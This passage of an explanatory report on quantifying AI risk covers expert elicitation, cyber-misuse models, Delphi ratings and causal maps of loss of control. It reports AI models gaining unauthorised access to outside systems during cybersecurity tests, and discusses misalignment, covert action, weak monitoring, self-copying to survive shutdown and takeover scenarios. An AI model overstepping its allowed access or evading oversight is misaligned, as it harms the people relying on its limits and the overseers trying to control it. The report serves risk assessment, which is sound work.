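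Some researchers have tried to estimate the final harm from uplift results. Murray and colleagues cite work by Righetti and Halstead, who start with a hypothetical finding, such as a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of science students who can complete a difficult laboratory task. They then estimate how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. A study could measure the change in students' performance, but the resulting change in epidemic risk is still a judgement.

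### Incident records

A single well-documented incident shows that a kind of failure is possible. To get a rate from incident records, the assessor also needs to know how many incidents the search missed and how many times one could have happened.

Anthropic had trouble with both when it looked for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models online. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, a fourth turned up in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further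 cases as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is far lower only because it includes a huge number of transcripts with no sign of internet access, in which this kind of incident could hardly have occurred. For a pathway that begins with a model connected to the internet, the smaller set is the better guide, even though the search that produced it was incomplete.

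Records can also reveal that a safeguard was missing. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters had been off for these chats over 11 months. Anthropic revised its February verdict downwards as a result. A company needs to measure both how many dangerous requests a filter catches and how much of its traffic goes through the filter. If a filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but covers only 90% of the traffic, about 11% of dangerous requests get through.

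Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They divide possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Anyone estimating risks in the second group has to do so without a past case. American insurers already do this for terrorism when the government asks them to estimate their losses from a detailed hypothetical attack on a named street corner.

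### The Delphi technique

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting such estimates from people who know the subject. One common form is the Delphi technique, which researchers first developed for military purposes. Koessler and Schuett describe the steps:

1. The organisers write questions about the probability or extent of particular events within a set period.
2. They send the questions to a group of experts, from a handful to more than a hundred.
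3. Each expert answers alone and explains their reasoning.
4. The organisers share the answers and the reasoning with the whole group, without names.
5. The experts revise their answers if they wish. The cycle continues until they agree or stop changing their minds, usually after two to four rounds.

Keeping the estimates anonymous makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague. Sharing the reasons behind the estimates is just as important, because it can expose a misunderstanding. If one expert gives a 40% chance that a shutdown fails and the others say 2%, the first may have assumed that the model had already copied itself elsewhere. Once everyone has read that explanation, the organisers can rewrite the question, or the others may decide that they had overlooked something. Even if the experts end up agreeing, they may all have made the same mistake.

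There is fairly good evidence on the Delphi method's accuracy for short-term questions. Koessler and Schuett cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, which found that Delphi groups usually did better than both ordinary group discussion and the average of separate individual judgements on known quantities and near-term forecasts. The results depended on how much detail the experts exchanged between rounds, and on their knowledge and forecasting skill.

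Koessler and Schuett found only one long-term study, which followed forecasts about the American mental health profession over 30 years. Participants correctly judged whether a scenario would occur in 14 of 18 cases, and their timing in those cases was accurate to within about one to five years. Random guessing would get 14 or more right less than 2% of the time, so the result was probably not luck. But the facilitators chose the scenarios, and some may have been easy to predict. Forecasting change within a familiar profession is also different from estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

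Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the technique for key risks, particularly before a company releases a model. They also suggest using it before training. The company would give experts the planned design, training data and computing power, along with the dangerous capabilities of similar models, and ask which of these capabilities the new model is likely to have. But outside experts would need confidential information that a company may not want to share, and a full exercise can take weeks or months.

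### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In December 2025, the AI risk organisation SaferAI combined several of these kinds of evidence in one study. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of how criminals and states might use AI in cyberattacks. The researchers chose the scenarios with help from four cybersecurity experts, favouring attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. The scenarios range from email fraud by amateurs, through ransomware and attacks on infrastructure, to espionage by the most capable states.

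Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Multiplying them gives the expected loss per year in dollars, so modest increases in several factors can combine into a large increase in loss. If AI hypothetically raised the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker by 20% each, the probability of success by 40%, and the damage by 10%, the expected loss would more than double.

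**Attack steps.** To estimate the probability of success, the team divided each attack into steps, using a public catalogue of 14 types of attacker activity called MITRE ATT&CK. They left out any step whose failure would not stop the attack. Every remaining step has to succeed, so they asked how likely each one was to succeed if the previous one had, and multiplied the answers. If an attack has five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time. Raising each step to 90% increases that to about 59%.

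This keeps the number of questions manageable, but it counts each step as either a success or a failure. If an attacker gets in but leaves traces, that step counts as a full success, even though the traces make the next step harder. Some attacks repeat the same type of activity several times, and the expert has to cover every repetition with a single estimate.

The team first estimated a baseline for all four factors, assuming attackers got no significant help from AI. They used past attack rates, case studies and reports from governments and security companies, and an expert reviewed each model. The data had large gaps because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet or do not know they were attacked.

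The team then needed evidence of how much AI would change each factor. Uplift studies would have measured this more directly, but they are expensive, cannot cover AI systems that do not exist yet, and are not feasible for some attackers, such as elite state hackers. The team instead looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and picked two. Cybench has 40 competition-style security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair.

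They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and chose five levels. For each level, they asked what value a factor would take if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to that level. For example, they might ask, "If attackers had an AI able to solve this puzzle, how many of them would there be?" The answers link a test score to a real-world quantity, but no data exist to check the link. The link is especially weak for deceiving people, a skill neither benchmark tests.

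The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, which made 50 sets of estimates. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes. After the first round, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, then gave a second and final round of estimates.

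They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the number of attackers has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks became harder.

The team also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as people might if they knew their view was unusual. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts did this and others hardly did. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size for a factor that AI was supposed to increase. These are reasons to look at individual answers before averaging them.

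For the other eight models, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked their estimates for implausible values. To test this method, the team also applied it to the ransomware model that the nine humans had assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high.

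The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, which may only mean that the five characters were too alike. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense if that AI could also solve all the easier ones.

The team turned each expert's guess and range into a probability distribution, then used Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a random value for every factor from these distributions, multiplies the values to get one possible annual loss, and repeats this many times. The results show the range of possible losses and how likely each part of it is. Each draw used a single expert's answers for all the factors, so that one expert's consistently high estimates would not be averaged away.

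In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time raised the expected loss above the baseline. The largest relative increase was in email fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI already helped attackers write personal messages and collect information about victims. An AI able to solve every task in the benchmarks would raise the risk further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The increase had no clear relationship to the attackers' skill.

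The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another explanation, according to Murray and colleagues, is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline. Where the baseline included a small chance of very large losses, a narrower range lowered the average even if the most likely value stayed the same. The fall may therefore come partly from the method, so it would be unwise to conclude that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

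Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, and they leave out new defences. Both choices raise the estimates, while the simulated experts' caution probably lowers them.

The figures are also out of date. The study's "state of the art" means the best scores known in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the Cybench tasks and an OpenAI system solved 12.5% of BountyBench. Anyone using the models now would need to enter current scores and check that the benchmarks are still hard enough to distinguish between AIs. The method allows for higher scores because the experts have already given estimates for them.

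### The MIT expert ratings

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a much broader exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2026. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks separately. They held three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers.

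For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones.

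Without new safeguards, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it was above 10% for five, and above 5% for all 24. These are the five risks that the experts rated most severe overall:

| Risk | No new safeguards (95% interval) | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
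| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals show how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than skilled general forecasters do, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such a survey. They also mention tournaments in which forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments defined catastrophe far more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable.

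The numbers are probably high in large part because of how harm was defined. A loss of $100 billion is much more common in history than a million deaths from a single cause, and an expert could have had either in mind. The scale also had no category for financial losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ended, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" began.

An assessor can't put these percentages directly into a fault tree. Competition between developers causes harm mostly by leading to other events, such as the release of an unsafe model, so an expert who gave it a 17% chance of catastrophe was estimating a whole chain of events rather than one step in it. The dangerous capabilities category also overlaps with the one for weapons and cyberattacks, because an AI that helped make a biological weapon could belong to both. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the probability that at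 least one of the catastrophes would happen, and they warn against inferring it from the separate ratings.

The ratings are more useful for comparing risks, though the ranking still depends on how the question is worded. Overreliance on AI came eighth when experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but only twentieth by severity. All the experts could choose from the full list of 24 risks, while only those who knew the subject rated a risk's severity.

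### Limits on single capabilities

Murray and colleagues call the capability limits in AI companies' safety frameworks "if-then scenarios". If tests show that a model has reached a certain level, for example in helping to make weapons, the company must add certain safeguards.

A rule like this has practical advantages. The company can test for a capability before anyone is harmed, and if a model clearly cannot perform a necessary step, it cannot complete a pathway that depends on that step. Staff also know in advance what to do when a test result comes in.

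Murray and colleagues object that nobody has measured the risk. They argue that a company using such a rule does not know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, and so cannot show that they are sufficient. The company may also overlook how attackers behave and how well victims are defended. Aviation regulators instead limit how often the dangerous event happens, whatever the cause. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

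A model can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could take over AI research and speed it up. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. Someone who knows only that a model has crossed it therefore can't tell whether the risk is low or high.

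The thresholds also change. Anthropic's August 2026 report updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Readers comparing two reports therefore need to check whether a different verdict reflects a change in the model or in the threshold.

### Finding the part that carries the conclusion

An assessment that divides a risk into parts may reach a low total for several reasons, some much stronger than others. Anthropic's August report separates its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong capabilities for acting covertly. Others concern propensities, such as the claim that severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Two are that safeguards are "likely" or "somewhat likely" to prevent various kinds of catastrophic harm even if a model is misaligned.

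If all these claims were equally well supported, the conclusion could still hold if one of them failed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

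METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither. METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

A reader can test any assessment the same way, by supposing that one claim is false and asking whether the total would still be low. If a new model turned out to be good at acting covertly, the conclusion here would depend on the evidence about alignment and safeguards, which the reviewers found much less convincing. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The low estimate therefore applies to the models of July 2026, and Anthropic would need stronger evidence on the other claims to reach the same conclusion about a more capable model. Its own list of limitations includes the possibility that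 capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

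## Mapping how sources influence one another

Separate estimates leave out how the sources affect one another. In an example from the Center for AI Safety, a race between AI developers leads one company to save money on information security. One of its models then leaks, and someone who wants to cause harm gets hold of it. An assessor could estimate competition, security and misuse correctly one by one and still miss that competition weakens security and that weak security makes misuse more likely.

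### Kinds of link

A source enables another event when that event could hardly happen without it. The leak enables an attack by someone the company would never have accepted as a customer. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes looking for such links between a model's abilities. Developers would track "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model needs before it can gain a dangerous one, to get an earlier warning.

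One source of risk amplifies another when it makes the other more likely or more harmful without being necessary for it. In another of the Center for AI Safety's examples, a military race leads countries to build AI-powered weapons. People could lose control of an AI system without that race, but more of them would die if the system had weapons. The race therefore makes losing control more harmful, though it may not make it more likely.

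A common cause makes several sources more likely at once. Competition is the usual example in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. The race might also push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues said that racing contributes to lobbying for deregulation.

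In a feedback loop, a source of risk affects itself. The Center for AI Safety imagines a research team that mistakes general improvements in AI for safety work. Models improve faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. Faster progress also adds to competitive pressure, so companies put even less effort into control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that when companies match each other's cuts to safety testing, they all end up with less safety than they would prefer and in roughly the same relative positions as before.

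Some experimental evidence supports this kind of loop. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. This supports drawing an arrow from falling behind to taking risks, but a simplified game can't show how strong that link is in the AI industry.

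One source can also make another less likely. Researchers disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would slow a race down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to wait or deploy, because every competitor would suffer it equally.

For example, suppose the first of two companies to deploy wins a prize worth 50, and deployment by either one carries a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each company 1,000. Each company then faces an expected cost of 100 whichever one deploys, so deploying first is worth 50 − 100 = −50, while waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −100. Deploying first is better by 50, and this difference would be the same if the disaster were ten times as bad.

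*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh that gives a different result. Two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The results may differ because the two models differ in what happens when one company holds back. In the example above, if both companies waited, each would get 0, which is better than −50. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, which fits this explanation. An assessor who draws an arrow from danger to competition should therefore ask whether rivals can see what the others are doing.

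### Making a causal map

Causal mapping is a way for a group to find these links and draw them. Koessler and Schuett describe four steps, using the example of a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid:

1. The group lists events that bear on the problem, such as missed deadlines, higher energy prices and tenants who do not sign up.
2. It clusters events that are similar or related, in this case under suppliers, tenants and project management.
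3. It draws arrows to show which events influence which. All three events above could raise the cost of the project.
4. It looks over the whole map for central events, clusters and feedback loops. Here, cost overruns turn out to be a major concern.

A whiteboard and sticky notes are enough to make the map. Specialised software usually costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, but it lets people take part remotely and anonymously. This might make it easier for experts from rival companies to work on the same map. The exercise is fairly quick, though leading the group can be difficult.

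Koessler and Schuett recommend causal mapping to AI companies, especially for studying competition. They also suggest using it to find out which dangerous capabilities help or hinder the development of others, so that companies know what to test for. They reproduce Losi's map of AI regulation, which shows that ineffective regulation may reduce support for new regulation. A team listing a model's dangers would probably never include this effect.

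### A small map of loss of control

Suppose a team wants to map how a company could lose control of a model. It collects five events besides the loss of control itself: developers compete, the company builds a misaligned model, its tests miss the problem, it launches early, and its safeguards fail after release. Competition belongs in a cluster for the outside world, and the other four in a cluster for the company. The team then draws these arrows:

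| From | To | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Misaligned model | Raises | Staff have less time to correct faults in training |
| Competition | Tests miss the problem | Raises | Testers have to finish before a rival's launch |
| Competition | Safeguards fail | Raises | Money for monitoring goes to the next model |
| Misaligned model | Tests miss the problem | Enables | There is now a problem to miss |
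| Tests miss the problem | Early launch | Raises | Nobody has a reason to delay |
| Early launch | Competition | Raises | Rivals hurry to catch up |
| Tests miss the problem | Safeguards fail | Raises | Staff choose light safeguards for a model they trust |
| Safeguards fail | Loss of control | Enables | Nothing else restrains the model |
| Safeguards fail | Competition | Disputed | A public failure may or may not slow the race |

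Competition has the most outgoing arrows on the map. It raises the chance of a misaligned model, failed tests and failed safeguards, so the assessor should not treat these three as independent.

The map also contains a loop in which competition leads to worse testing, which leads to an early launch, which leads to more competition. Every route to losing control passes through the failure of safeguards, and a company that can do little about its rivals can still spend more on safeguards.

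Counting arrows is only a rough guide to importance, since one strong link may matter more than three weak ones. Noting the evidence for each arrow also helps. The race experiment gives some support to the arrows from competition. The arrow from failed tests to light safeguards is a guess, though a company could check it against its own past decisions.

### Milestones towards transformative AI

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024; first appeared in 2021) use causal maps to look for early warnings of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. Their "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air, are milestones that make many others possible. On a map, a canary is an event with many outgoing arrows or a bottleneck before an important one.

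Their more detailed example draws on interviews with 25 experts from fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. The interviewer asked what prevented machine learning from matching an average adult at the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. Asking about limitations lets experts use what they know from their daily work, whereas few of them have any expertise in the path to human-level AI. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the limitations into milestones, drew arrows between them and found three possible canaries:

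- breaking information into separate, abstract parts, which they expected to help with grammar, mathematical reasoning and forming concepts;
- flexible memory, which would help a model keep learning and revise old interpretations;
- recognising things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows by themselves, and they call the map far from definitive. It also reflects what experts thought machine learning lacked at the time. In a full exercise, the experts would draw the map themselves, and the organisers would set a low bar for calling a milestone a canary, or early warning sign, because watching a few unimportant milestones does less harm than missing an important one. Cremer and Whittlestone also caution that a good map of milestones could serve as a research plan and speed up the progress they want to warn about.

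Koessler and Schuett later used the map as an example of causal mapping, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, also a later work, suggests finding crucial capabilities by counting outgoing arrows. But Cremer and Whittlestone said the only way to learn how accurate the method is would be to try it and track its predictions, and the 2024 reprint still calls it a prototype.

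### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, set out to map the debate about catastrophic risk from AI. It built on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that laid out the main disagreements. The team expanded the diagram using a literature review and expert discussions, and described the result in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

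The map starts with general beliefs about AI and analogies, such as the one with human evolution. It then covers possible routes to human-level AI, how quickly AI's abilities might grow, whether training could produce a model with its own optimisation process, and how safety research could help. The outcomes include a takeover by an AI system or coalition with a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and a gradual loss of control in which nobody seizes power.

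One path begins with the disputed question of whether advanced AI will act as an agent that pursues goals. If it does, it is more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. People also disagree about whether it could succeed. The answer affects how fast its abilities might grow, and therefore the chance of a catastrophe. Two people who disagree about that chance can follow the path to find the step where they first disagree.

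An arrow on the MTAIR map means that information about one event changes the estimate of another, whether or not the first event causes the second. For instance, a late safety report may be a sign that a company is rushing a launch, but forcing the company to publish on time would not slow the launch down. Anyone using a map to choose safeguards needs to know which arrows are causal.

The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and use them to calculate the chance of each outcome. *Elicitation for modeling transformative AI risks* explains that the team first had to find out whether experts meant the same things by the same terms. The team designed an exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices, but at that point they had tried it only among themselves. They also thought the map might be more valuable than the probabilities.

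*A model based approach to AI existential risk*, a later article from the project, presents a working numerical model that is much simpler in structure than the full map. Its main part is a chain of six steps from Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Estimates from the report's reviewers gave a median probability of existential catastrophe of 9.15%, but the reviewers differed greatly. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept the six steps.

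The model also treats the uncertainties in the six estimates as independent, although the article says they probably are not. A reviewer who is too pessimistic about one step, for example, may be too pessimistic about the others. According to a comment under the article, participants in a workshop on the model also found that it did not show clearly enough how detecting a misaligned system would affect the decision to deploy it.

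In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) continued this work with language models. Meyer's system extracts the causal structure of a written argument and then adds probabilities. It did this for Carlsmith's argument in minutes, compared with weeks by hand. Meyer says the extraction is imperfect and the validation preliminary, so someone still has to check the causal links against the original text.

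### Adding strengths to the arrows

An ordinary causal map gives no probabilities and does not distinguish strong links from weak ones. It also does not show whether several causes must all occur or whether one is enough, although MTAIR's diagrams sometimes add symbols for this. It usually omits timing too, which Cremer and Whittlestone suggest adding in future work, since a canary, or early warning sign, is useful only if there is time to act on it.

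A fuzzy cognitive map gives each arrow a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight means an increase in the cause increases the effect, and a negative weight means it reduces the effect (*Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, 2026). The further the weight is from zero, the stronger the influence. These maps can contain loops, and an analyst can run them forward in rounds to see what happens.

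In an invented example, the prospect of profit always pushes competition up, with a weight of 0.5. Competition leads to safety shortcuts (0.8), shortcuts lead to public alarm (0.6), and alarm reduces competition (−0.7). In a simple version of the method, an event is on in the next round if the weights acting on it in the current round add up to more than zero.

If competition starts alone in round one, shortcuts begin in round two and alarm in round three. In round four, alarm outweighs profit and competition stops. Shortcuts then stop in round five and alarm in round six, so competition starts again in round seven. This cycle depends on a single uncertain number, the weight from alarm to competition. If that weight were −0.4, alarm would never outweigh profit, and competition, shortcuts and alarm would all continue indefinitely.

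*The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes a map that a language model drew from a newspaper article about AI by Henry Kissinger and colleagues. In one of the map's loops, growth in human cognition increases people's interaction with AI, which then reduces human cognition. The map predicts that generative AI will grow in waves. This prediction is based on the language model's interpretation of the article's claims, so it is not independent evidence about what AI will do.

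Engineers also use these maps. Wang, Guo and Feng (2025) chose them for *A Token-FCM based risk assessment method for complex engineering designs* because risks in a complicated design can affect each other in both directions. The researchers use group judgements to set up the map.

A fuzzy cognitive map can help an assessor see whether a loop might grow, settle down or repeat, but its weights cannot go into a fault tree because they are not probabilities. A weight of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance, and a round does not correspond to a month or a year. Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that numbers may give a false sense of certainty when the question is very broad.

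### Removing loops for a Bayesian network

Assessors can calculate probabilities from a map by turning it into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of its probability for every combination of its direct causes. They start with the events that have no causes in the diagram and follow the arrows, multiplying conditional probabilities. This doesn't work if the arrows form a loop, because each event in the loop depends on another, so none of them can be calculated first.

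Suppose each of two rival companies shortens its safety tests exactly when the other does. The probability that company A shortens its tests, given that company B does, is 1, and the same is true the other way round. These figures do not determine how likely it is that both companies shorten their tests or that neither does. Multiplying them would give a probability of 1 that both do, and the same calculation would give a probability of 1 that neither does. The two outcomes cannot happen together, so their probabilities cannot add up to 2.

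Jackson and colleagues explain that standard Bayesian networks cannot represent feedback loops directly. Wisakanto and colleagues leave network models with loops to future research.

One solution is to spread the loop over time. Company A's tests in the first quarter affect company B's in the second, which affect company A's in the third. No arrow points back in time, so the loop is gone and the assessor can estimate each step. The drawback is the extra work, since ten events over eight quarters become 80 events. The number of probabilities needed for each event also doubles with every yes-or-no cause, from 8 for three causes to 1,024 for ten.

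Cutting the loop is simpler. An analyst can remove its weakest arrow or replace the whole loop with one event, such as "by the end of 2027, the leading companies have halved the time they spend on safety tests." A single event preserves the effect of the race but leaves out the points where someone could interrupt it. The MTAIR map has no loops and treats the race to human-level AI as an input, so a frightening incident later in the map cannot slow that race.

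The assessor should record any arrows removed, because leaving out a link that worsens the race tends to make the estimated risk too low, while leaving out one that slows the race tends to make it too high.

### When two groups draw different maps

Two competent groups may draw different maps of the same risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that this makes the groups' results hard to compare, even before anyone argues about the probabilities. The groups should first check that they use words in the same way, since one may use "loss of control" for a failed shutdown and the other for a takeover. MTAIR's card-sorting exercise was meant to check this.

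People mapping how sources of risk influence one another need to separate disagreements about the map's structure from disagreements about the numbers in it. *Elicitation for modeling transformative AI risks* gives an example in which some people expect AI to be aligned by default, while others think vanishingly few possible AI systems would be. These views may need different maps. People who disagree only about when a very powerful AI will arrive can use the same map with different dates.

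Some differences between maps are omissions. If one group has forgotten about customers, it can add them. For other differences, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a discussion led by a mediator, with a majority vote if the experts cannot agree. This produces a single map, but the majority may remove a correct arrow that only one specialist understands.

Fuzzy cognitive maps are easier to combine because the analyst can average their weights. *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) mixes several experts' maps and measures how far each map's predicted pattern differs from the mixture's. The organisers could use this to find the expert with the most unusual map and ask that expert to explain it.

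But an average can misrepresent everyone. Suppose one group thinks public warnings about AI speed up the race by convincing governments that the technology is powerful, and gives that arrow a weight of 0.6. Another group thinks warnings slow the race and gives the arrow −0.6. The average of zero would mean that warnings have no effect, which neither group believes.

If a disagreement about how sources influence one another remains, it is better to keep both maps and calculate the total risk from each. If the totals are close, the assessor can leave the dispute unsettled. If they are far apart, the assessor can change one arrow at a time to find which ones account for the gap, then look for evidence about those. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* lets users choose how much weight to give different experts and lines of argument, so they can see how much the result depends on those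 choices.

The gap may also come from disagreement about the timing or severity of events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, the sceptical and concerned groups gave very different chances of a catastrophe by 2100. They were much closer on whether AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years, with median estimates of 30% and 40%. Such groups might draw much the same arrows and disagree mainly about how long each step would take.

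## Combining the estimates into a total

### Formulas and limits

To turn a causal map into a probability, the assessor works out the probability of each route to the harm and then combines those probabilities.

For a route that needs three sources, the formula is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Longer routes, such as Carlsmith's six-step chain, follow the same rule, which holds whether or not the events are related. If the events are independent, the assessor can multiply their separate estimates.

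For alternative routes, it is easiest to work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1. If the routes are independent:

P(A or B or C) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))

*Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, uses both formulas in a small example. A system fails if one part fails (probability 0.1) or if three other parts all fail (individual probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1). The chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012, so the chance that the system fails is 1 − (0.988 × 0.9), or about 0.11.

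Assessors often have separate estimates but don't know how the sources are related. The estimates still limit what the total can be:

| | All the sources occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | Add the probabilities and subtract one less than the number of sources (0 if the result is negative) | The largest single probability |
| Highest possible | The smallest single probability | The sum of the probabilities (1 if the sum is larger) |

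For example, if two safeguards work with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the chance that both work is between 0.7 and 0.8. The limits are much less informative for unlikely events. If two safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the chance that both fail could be anything from 0 to 0.1.

### Three sources with a common cause

Suppose a company loses control of a model only if the model is misaligned, the company's tests miss the problem, and its safeguards fail to contain the model. Suppose also that there is a 0.5 probability that competition is intense, and that intense competition makes all three more likely.

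| | Intense competition | No intense competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company builds a misaligned model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tests miss the problem | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.046 |

The three sources are independent within each case, so multiplying down each of the first two columns gives the chance of all three. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall figures are averages of the two columns.

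An assessor who had only the separate overall probabilities and assumed independence would calculate 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.024. The correct answer is 0.046, almost twice as high.

The chain rule shows where the difference comes from. If the company has built a misaligned model, the chance that competition is intense rises from 50% to 75%, which raises the chance that the tests miss the problem from 0.4 to 0.5. If the tests miss it, the chance of intense competition rises to 90%, which raises the chance that the safeguards fail from 0.3 to 0.46. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.5 and 0.46 gives 0.046.

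In principle, experts could get the right total without mentioning competition, as long as they estimated each source on the assumption that the earlier ones had occurred. This is difficult in practice because they would have to infer what conditions at the company are like from the fact that its model is misaligned, and then work out how those conditions affect the safeguards.

If the assessor knows only the three overall probabilities, the total could be anywhere from 0, if the three events never happened together, to 0.2, if the tests and safeguards failed every time the company built a misaligned model. If the assessor is confident that each source makes the others more likely, the lowest possible total rises to 0.024, which is the figure calculated by assuming independence.

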